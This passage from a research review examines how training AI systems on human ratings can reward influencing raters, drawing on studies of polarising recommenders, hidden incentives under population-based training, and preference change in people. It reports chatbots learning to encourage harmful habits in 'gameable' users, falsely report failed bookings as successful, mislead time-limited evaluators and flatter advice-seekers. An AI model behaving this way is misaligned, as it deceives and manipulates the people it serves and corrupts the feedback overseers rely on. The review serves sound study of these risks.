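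**Longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible.** If a form of influence takes ten steps, a system trained on nine-step episodes never completes it, so training can't reward it. Teaching someone a complicated idea or wearing down a conviction may be like this. Farquhar and colleagues give a two-step toy example in which a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by pushing the person into the water and then taking the path. Shortening the horizon removes influence that needs time, but the system can still do anything that takes only one step.

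**Influence has more time to recover its cost.** Time spent changing a person is time not spent pleasing them as they are. The system can convert Bob in a single step, yet under real-time ratings it takes a horizon of 3 for the conversion to pay. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this pattern, for processes that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a fixed result.
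- The person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
- The change is irreversible.

Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be the average reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after the change, as the changed person scores it. Let $\bar r_{\text{original}}$ be the best long-run average available to any policy that never changes the person, as the original person scores it. If

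$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{original}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive ε, then with a long enough horizon every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person.

The proof relies on the change causing only a fixed loss. The system needs some number of steps to reach the right state and take the action, and whatever it loses in those steps, averaged over the whole horizon, shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Once h is large enough, the advantage over the h steps after the change exceeds εh. Only finitely many policies leave the person unchanged, so with a long enough horizon, changing the person beats all of them.

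The theorem gives no estimate of how long that is. Its conditions also aren't necessary. Bob reverts as soon as the system stops, which violates the last condition, yet influencing him still yields more reward. The theorem adds up rewards without discounting, and with a discount factor well below 1, a change may never increase the total reward, however long the system runs. The higher average may also come from the state of the world that the system reaches, with the change in the person only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive includes this case, as does Carey's impact incentive.

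A standard learning algorithm can learn to change users' preferences for later gain without being programmed to do so. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) let a Q-learning recommender choose political content for simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their new views succeed more consistently. Because the users were simulated, the result is only weak evidence of how easily real people polarise.

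The recommender doesn't need access to the user's opinions either. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The system can't distinguish them by their clicks. A policy that pushes everyone towards politics may still increase the system's reward on average.

Later clicks can also go up because the audience changes, without anyone changing their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. This can raise a recommender's measured performance. The paper distinguishes this from a change in a given user's interests, as when seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate later. An objective with a long horizon can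 reward both kinds of change, but a model of one person omits the change of audience.

A longer horizon helps by making long-term harm count. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. A user who still trusts the recommendations gives clickbait the higher reward, but then becomes disillusioned and gives less reward to later recommendations. Clickbait scores higher with a horizon of 1, which leaves out that later loss, but news scores higher with any longer horizon because the loss outweighs the extra clicks.

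That holds if the recommender looks equally far ahead at every step. If training uses episodes with a fixed end, clickbait still earns the most reward at the last recommendation, because there is no later reward to lose. The two set-ups can differ in this way even with the same nominal horizon.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested the idea that a longer horizon would discourage clickbait. But a longer horizon reveals a harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Clickbait lowers it because disillusioned users click less. Bob, however, is delighted with his conspiracy theories once his preferences have changed, and he keeps giving +100, so no horizon is long enough to make his conversion look like a mistake.

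Some influence increases total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one numerical example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off, eventually turning negative. Influence is worse than doing nothing up to a horizon of 5, better from 6 to 15, and worse again from 16. They also construct a case in which influence is better at every odd horizon and worse at every even one, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

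A real system can influence people in many ways, and each increases the system's reward over its own range of planning horizons. A developer who lengthens the horizon to stop clickbait may move it into the range where getting users addicted increases reward. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and leave open whether recommenders in use discover such strategies. Their examples are small, and they chose the rewards themselves. These examples prove that no general rule of the form "keep the horizon short" or "make it long" removes every incentive to influence people, but they don't show which horizons are dangerous for a particular product.

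### An invented example with three strategies

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between momentary influence and lasting change. One person rates a chatbot's answers over repeated rounds, and the chatbot follows one of three strategies throughout.

Plain answers get a rating of 6 each round. Flattering answers get 8 because the flattery makes the rater overestimate them, and would get 5 if somebody corrected the rater's error before each rating. Taste-shaping answers push the rater towards a kind of answer that the chatbot can easily supply. The rater dislikes them at first and gives 4, but comes to like them by the second round and gives 9 from then on.

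| Horizon | Plain | Flattering | Flattering, error corrected | Taste-shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | 30 | 49 |

With a horizon of 1, flattery scores highest and taste-shaping lowest. Flattery leads taste-shaping by 4 points after the first round, but the gap shrinks by 1 point in each later round, so the two are level at a horizon of 5 and taste-shaping leads from 6 onwards. If the change of taste is irreversible, Theorem 1 guarantees that taste-shaping eventually overtakes flattery, because its long-run average is 9 and flattery's is 8.

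With endless rounds and a discount factor γ, flattery is worth 8/(1 − γ) and taste-shaping is worth 4 + 9γ/(1 − γ). The two are equal when

$$8 = 4(1-\gamma) + 9\gamma = 4 + 5\gamma$$

which gives γ = 0.8. Below that flattery is the better strategy, and above it taste-shaping is.

The developers might notice the flattery and have someone correct the rater's error every time. With a horizon of 1, this works as they hoped, and plain answers win with 6, against 5 for flattery and 4 for taste-shaping. With a horizon of 3, flattery drops from 24 to 15, but taste-shaping now wins with 22, against 18 for plain answers. Before the correction, taste-shaping needed a horizon of 6 to win because it had to outscore flattery. Afterwards it needs only 2, and the discount factor at which it takes over falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

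The correction doesn't lower the scores for taste-shaping because those scores contain no error. By the second round the rater really likes those answers, and would say so again the next day. The developers would see an average rating of about 7.3 over three rounds, compared with 6 for plain answers, and could easily take the higher rating as a sign of a better chatbot.

The first score of 4 is the only reason taste-shaping gives up reward now for more later, and the only reason a short horizon discourages it. If the rater had liked the taste-shaping answers immediately and given them 8.5, those answers would have won at every horizon, including 1, and training would have changed the rater's taste without counting any later scores.

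## How lasting change can arise without any planning for it

Training with a horizon of 1 gives a model no incentive to sacrifice immediate reward to change the rater's preferences, but those preferences may change anyway. People can come to like whatever a system keeps showing them, developers can select models based on results over a longer period than the training objective covers, and rating can itself change what the rater likes.

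### People come to like what they see

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike) uses a small simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a neural network predicts what that user will click on, and the system uses the prediction to choose the article at the top of the page. The network learns only to predict the current click. After each step, users who like what they find become more likely to return, and the user's interest in the type of article at the top increases, whether or not they clicked on it.

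The second change is modelled on the illusory truth effect: people find a claim more believable once they have met it before. If $W$ is the list of a user's interests in the ten topics and the system shows topic $a$, the new list is

$$W' = \frac{W + 0.003\, e_a}{\lVert W + 0.003\, e_a \rVert}$$

where $e_a$ is a list with 1 for topic $a$ and 0 for the others. The division keeps the length of the list constant, so what one topic gains, the others lose.

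Suppose a reader's interests are 0.8 in politics and 0.6 in sport. If a recommender correctly identifies politics as the favourite and shows it a hundred times, this rule changes the interests to about 0.88 and 0.47. A recommender that alternates between the topics leaves them at about 0.78 and 0.62. Both change the reader's interests, but the accurate one moves them about six times as far, measured by the angle between the old interests and the new.

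For their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues reran the full simulation 100 times with different random numbers, making ten recommendations at each of 2,000 steps. Preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random. They drifted faster when recommendations were accurate, because an accurate system shows a user the same topic more often. Removing the system's incentive to control users' interests slowed the drift but did not stop it.

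The simulated users drift because the programmers wrote a rule that makes them drift, and Krueger and colleagues call their environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". So the simulation can't be used to measure how strongly exposure shapes real tastes. It does show that if exposure increases liking at all, a recommender designed only to predict the next click will change people, and will usually change them more as its predictions improve.

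What Farquhar and colleagues call stability is missing here. They call a part of the world stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, so that a system with no motive to influence it can be left to act. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Removing a system's incentive to influence something protects that thing if it is stable in this way. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many influences. But they add that this could fail, much as in Carey's example of the persuasive videos, if the content that most interests someone also radicalises them. Stability seems hard to prove, though a single bad example is enough to disprove it.

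Calling preferences "stable" is a claim about harm, but the simulation measures only how far they move. A reader who drifts from football to cooking hasn't obviously been harmed, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't really know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

Carroll and colleagues are less willing to assume that accidental changes are milder than planned ones. They imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, successful training will shift them, even though the reward never depended on those preferences.

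### Selection outside the learner

Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm's outputs cause in its own inputs. The shift can be welcome, as when an effective collision alarm makes crashes rarer and so changes the data it later receives. It's less welcome when a recommender improves its accuracy by making its users easier to predict.

In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. Performance includes later steps, so an incentive can be present even when the training objective doesn't count that improvement. The incentive is revealed to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

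Ordinary training with a horizon of 1 should hide the incentive to change users. The experiments test whether it stays hidden when developers add a second layer of optimisation, population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side, and after every T steps it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy keeps everything the original learned, so selection can act directly on behaviour. Each learner's training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop.

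They devised two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that has become visible to it. In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average 0, and training penalises the squared error. Guessing 0 for each gives the lowest immediate penalty. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The first number has a variance of 1, so the average penalty for guessing $g$ is $g^2 + 1$. Moving the guess from 0 to just above 0.5 therefore raises the current penalty from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the penalty due to the other number's variance at the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts the higher penalty now to reduce the later one.

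The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating fails the test because it means accepting less reward now for a better environment later, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks to reshape its users.

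Learners without an outer loop passed both tests almost every time, except for a Q-learner in the dilemma. With population-based training, they often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. The reward function was the same throughout.

One reason is that an outer loop can measure reward over a longer stretch of time. When Krueger and colleagues swapped in a different outer loop, which added up reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was above 1. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. They explain this by a correlation between present and past behavior. Agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, so they tend to be in better circumstances, and the outer loop favors them as a result. If one learner in a population of cooperators, each earning 0, switches to defecting,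 it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it. At the next step the original earns −1/2 because of its earlier defection, which is less than any cooperator earns, and the same happens to its copy a step later.

A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It tends to repeat its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes from steps that follow cooperation, and cooperating doesn't look worse than defecting. To get this result, the experimenters had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting and fix its starting state. Without a set-up of this kind, it always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a problem with two actions.

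In the news simulation, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster, and users' interests shifted faster and further. Some of this drift could be a side effect of the higher accuracy, since more accurate recommenders cause more drift anyway. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared systems at the same accuracy. Above about 60 per cent accuracy, selection among learners was associated with larger changes in users, and below that with smaller ones. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

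They also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy soon moves on and the next occupant gets the benefit, so investing no longer helps it to win selection. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, except that small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the recommender, combining context swapping with population-based training made no noticeable difference to how fast or how far users changed. In the rerun by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping slowed learning and drift at first, but later made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger than before. This is what one would expect if much of the drift never came from an incentive, because swapping removes a learner's incentive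 to change people but doesn't stop them from changing in response to what they see.

An outer loop doesn't have to be an algorithm. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), an essay on how AI systems might come to have long-term aims, suggests treating engineers' tuning as a weak outer loop. Suppose a company runs two versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with more clicks. The company has then selected for clicks over a month, even if each version learned only from immediate clicks. The essay leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter, because engineers choose among far fewer candidates than a formal outer loop does.

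### What retraining adds

Repeated retraining can lengthen the horizon a system optimizes over, even without a population of learners and even if nobody tells the system to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues show this with recommenders like YouTube's in 2016, which pick each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the session. Developers deploy such a system, collect the resulting sessions, and retrain the predictor on them.

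An example with invented numbers shows how planning can gradually emerge. Video A holds people for 10 minutes, and then they leave. Video B holds them for 5, and the system follows it with a video that adds 3. B's total is only 8 minutes, so the system shows A first. But the data also show that a different follow-up to B would have added 20 minutes, and after retraining the system uses that one. In the next batch of data, B leads to 25 minutes in total, so the system starts to open with B. It now gives up 5 minutes at the start for more viewing time later, although each round of training only fitted predictions to past sessions.

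Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between measuring how well the current policy does and switching to the actions that scored best. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the policy with the highest long-term total. They conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be the longest period that any of its metrics covers. They say that some practitioners already knew this, but that they had found no published argument for it. In practice, good predictions are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and companies filter and reorder recommendations for variety. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was an open question how much these factors weaken the effect.

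If the metric counts only the current click, retraining doesn't lengthen the horizon, but it can still make a change in preferences last. Readers whose feed has drawn them towards crime clips supply the new training data, so the retrained model learns, correctly, that they like crime clips and shows them more. Fresh data corrects a model's errors about what users like, but it doesn't undo changes that have brought their preferences into line with the model. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for a reward model that developers periodically refit to a person's ratings, because a person who has changed may ask to stay as they are.

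### Short-term training and short-term aims

Nothing so far has required the models to have aims. Some writers on AI safety also ask what a capable model would come to care about after training with a horizon of 1. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the model itself pursues only immediate results, and argues that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. Training compares outputs by their immediate reward, and two models with different aims can earn the same immediate reward but behave differently once they have a chance to influence the future.

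*Non-myopia stories* gives a reason why training might produce a long-term aim rather than a short-term one. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a simpler goal than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight", and training may favour the simpler goal if both score equally well. The example is hypothetical, and the argument depends on an assumption about which goals are simple for a neural network.

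Another of the essay's examples bears more directly on ratings, because the rater is the one who considers long-term effects. A programmer scores each new feature that an AI system adds to a product by guessing how many users it will attract. The system receives the reward immediately, but to score well it has to anticipate the programmer's guess, and one way to do that is to predict how the feature would affect user numbers. If the programmer expects a habit-forming feature to bring people back, the system is rewarded for designing one before anybody has formed the habit. Users' later preferences have no causal path to the reward, so by the incentive criterion the system has no incentive to change them, but training still favours features that the programmer expects to change them.

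### How giving a rating can change the rater

The act of rating, as well as the output being rated, may change a person's preferences. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the idea that people have little direct insight into why they choose what they choose, so they may learn their own preferences much as they learn other people's, by looking at past behaviour and making sense of it. A rating is one such behaviour, so a rater who picks an answer because of its confident tone may later take that choice as evidence that they like such answers.

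Lasting change without planning is most plausible where the rater had no firm view beforehand, which may be common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters improvise many of the responses developers collect. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

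Psychologists have tested the effect of choosing on liking for more than fifty years, mostly with the free-choice paradigm. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises, the rejected item's rating falls, or both. Izuma and Murayama's (2013) review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, draws attention to a serious flaw that Chen and Risen had identified, which is that ratings are noisy. Suppose someone's real liking for two prints is 6 and 4, but they happen to rate both 5 at first. They will probably choose the print they really like more, and a second, more typical rating gives 6 and 4. The ratings have spread apart by two points even though the person's liking for the prints hasn't changed.

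Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the choice arbitrary, so that it carries no information about existing tastes. Studies that do this have produced conflicting results. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people came to prefer faces they had chosen arbitrarily. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people chose blindly between landscapes they had rated equally, and the changes in their ratings did not differ significantly between chosen and rejected pictures (p = 0.62). The researchers were not surprised, because the effect is small at best.

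The older experiments also gave different results on how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two of them. Frey and colleagues found a shift in ratings of books that held steady for 30 minutes. Walster, who asked about jobs, found no shift immediately after the choice, a shift towards the rejected job after 4 minutes, a shift towards the chosen job after 15, and none after 90.

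Stronger evidence of lasting change comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose the more attractive of two faces in each of twenty trials. In ten trials participants also typed an explanation, and in five of those the screen showed the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 17 per cent of these swaps. All 32 rated every face later that day, and 25 did so again online after an average of 16 days. The table gives the average gap in rated attractiveness between the face they had originally chosen and the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

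| Trial | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Choice, then explanation | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Choice, swap, then explanation | 0.38 | 0.55 |

When people explained a choice they hadn't made, their ratings shifted towards the face they had rejected. Explaining a real choice also shifted ratings further towards the chosen face, which matters more for ordinary rating work because it involves no deception. Neither effect was detectable two weeks later, but a study of 25 people could easily have missed a modest one.

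The change lasted longer in political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people at Lund University to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve policy statements. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, after the software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer, while the rest also had to explain it. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the issues again a few minutes later and once more after about a week, and only then learned that their answers had been altered.

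The attitudes of the 140 people in the analysis had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger in the group that gave reasons. A second experiment with 232 people fully replicated the findings. Participants who scored higher on analytical skill corrected more of the false answers, but those more involved in politics did not.

The difference from the faces may be that a person who has argued for a policy still has the arguments a week later, whereas there is little to remember about why one face looked nicer than another. Such changes can also extend beyond the question asked. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey replies during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the alterations, and their voting intentions shifted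 too. But that was within a single session, and *Depolarizing American voters*, which used false feedback to make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, claims only that the effect held "at least momentarily".

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what was the most they would pay. Students with above-median digits offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, yet individuals ranked the products sensibly. An arbitrary first number seemed to set the level, and later valuations stayed consistent with it. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Even the original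 result is little evidence of a lasting change if the valuations all came from one sitting.

People who rate AI answers can miss the same kind of switch. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of answers and justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then called the other answer specific and accurate, though it said Lucifer was a planet. Wu did not record which kind of answer raters preferred afterwards. If the political results carry over, the risk is greatest when an answer sways a rater who must then write down why it was better, because the written reasons could make the preference outlast the first impression.

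## Evidence that model outputs sway ratings as they are given

An output that sways its rater in the moment gets a higher rating without being any better. To detect this, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters, such as an answer key, a program's test results or the opinion of people who never read the output. Even then, a gap between rating and quality may mean that the output misled the rater, or that the rater likes its style and will still like it the next day. And an experiment showing that raters favour something doesn't establish that training on their ratings makes a model produce it.

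### Training on users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find out what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. A language model simulated each user and scored the replies. The chatbots were trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

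Training ran in rounds. The chatbot talked to the simulated users, the researchers picked out the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, and an update made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single conversations, which is the kind of feedback that companies get from their users for free. There were four settings:

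| Setting | What earned a good rating | Turns counted | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking help | Good news about a booking that had failed out of the user's sight | 2 | To report success falsely, or to cast doubt on the plan |
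| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after going ahead | 2 | To make going ahead more likely |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, with some lapses in the risky-choice one. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The evidence that quality had not risen came from sources other than the ratings: the booking tool had returned an error, the simulation recorded whether the user took the harmful action, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the replies.

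Two of the settings counted a single rating, so a horizon of 1 was enough, as the incentive argument predicts. The other two added up the ratings from two turns. This mattered in the risky-choice setting, where an early reply influenced the user's decision, and the user came back pleased and rated the next reply higher. That influence outlasts one rating, but it works through what the user did, and the simulation contains no lasting change in what the user wants. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, but training was unstable, and they suspect that their method is poor at optimising over many steps, so the result is weak evidence about long horizons either way.

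They then asked what happens if most users can't be swayed. In therapy conversations, they divided the simulated users into those who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, whom they called "gameable", and those who would not. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their harmful habits and give everyone else proper advice.

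In one comparison, two versions of a user called Mateo send the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. Their profiles differ only in character traits, with one Mateo described as independent and the other as gullible. The trained chatbot offers to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but tells the gullible one that his staff and family are to blame.

Williams and colleagues point out that this follows from the objective, since any single way of treating both groups would earn less reward. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, chatbots could also learn to distinguish the groups by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in the first message, or by the user's reaction in the second turn, though this was a little harder in some runs. Paid annotators are less exposed to this targeting because a model usually has no information about who will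 rate its answer, but it can still learn whatever raises annotators' ratings on average.

The first of the researchers' two remedies was to mix standard safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers a false sense of security. The tests were also poor at detecting harmful chatbots. Many scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users was indistinguishable from it.

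The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the veto was clearly the best. In booking help, the veto stopped the false reports of success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, which the veto model was worse at recognising. In therapy talk and political questions, the veto removed much of the problematic material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

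These experiments show what happens when a model is trained on a certain kind of rating, which the researchers chose by writing the simulated users' instructions. They don't show how many real people rate this way. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough, and their 2 per cent result supports this.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether chatbots change raters. In therapy talk, a gameable user is already inclined to reward bad advice, and the chatbot exploits that inclination. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" fits better when a system changes people in deeper and more lasting ways, for example in their preferences or values.

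### Raters with money on the right answer

The best evidence that training can make a model more misleading to real people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which tested models that are now very old. They chose two tasks with an answer key and compared human judgments of each model's output before and after training.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer key came from several readers who had no time limit. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs, and tests, averaging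 34 per problem, determined whether each program worked. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output was produced before or after training.

Three training runs used different rewards. One used a reward model trained to imitate human verdicts on this same question-answering task. Another used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For the programming run, there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the run rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

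| Training reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

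The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three runs. The last column covers only problems a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a different mix of problems. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the question task, training made them completely sure of a wrong answer more often.

The evaluators had a factual question to answer and a financial reason to get it right, so anyone who accepted a wrong answer was mistaken by their own standard. A taste for a certain style therefore can't easily explain these numbers. Reduced effort doesn't explain them either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after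 the training, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

The problem seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. In the two question-answering runs, the rewards came from the judgments of people other than the evaluators in the table. The models learned what scored well on this imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and it swayed the evaluators too. For programming, the stand-in involved no human ratings. Wen and colleagues modelled it on how their evaluators check code, after a pilot study found that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. That run is evidence about weak checking in general, and only indirectly about ratings.

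The time limit matters because few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50 per cent. Even before the training, evaluators had an error rate of 42.9 per cent, only a little better than guessing, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. After the training, they did worse than guessing. With an hour, they would presumably have made fewer mistakes, though plenty of real rating work is just as hurried. Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators with more time or greater skill, and they didn't ask anyone to judge the answers again later, so we don't know how long the effect on their judgment lasted.

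### Advice that takes the rater's side

Personal advice has no answer key, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were involved in and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. In two experiments, a total of 1,605 people in the United States imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, without knowing the verdict. Each read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, and then rated it.

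In a third experiment, 800 people each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. A preprint under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the set-up in more detail.

The table gives the difference that the supportive replies made, in points on a seven-point scale.

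| Experiment | Rated quality of the replies | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first version | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, second version | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the supportive replies roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive model more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

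Higher ratings for supportive replies could accurately reflect what these raters wanted, since many people enjoy having someone take their side and would readily say so. But the replies also affected the ratings by changing what people believed about the conflict. Once a reply has convinced someone that they did nothing wrong, a reply that agrees with them seems accurate.

Some evidence suggests that people didn't recognise the support as flattery. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the supportive model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports three separate experiments in which people considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who knowingly enjoys flattery wouldn't describe it as unbiased, so a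 preference for flattery is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, neither result shows how people would have rated the models if they had recognised the flattery.

The size of the effect is harder to determine, because Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition. They left it out because people often took replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a negative reaction to the critical reply rather than a positive reaction to the supportive one. In the live chats, participants discussed their own conflicts, which nobody else judged. Some of them may have been in the right, and the supportive model may have been giving them good advice. Everyone answered in the same session, so the experiments can't show whether the change in belief, let alone any change in what people want from advice, was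 still there a week later.

No model was trained on these ratings. The ratings favour flattery, and Cheng and colleagues infer that training on such data has probably already pushed models towards it. They also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. This result is consistent with the inference but does not confirm it, because models can also pick up flattery from the text they first learn from. Williams and colleagues say it is somewhat unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning.

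### Labels, style and public rankings

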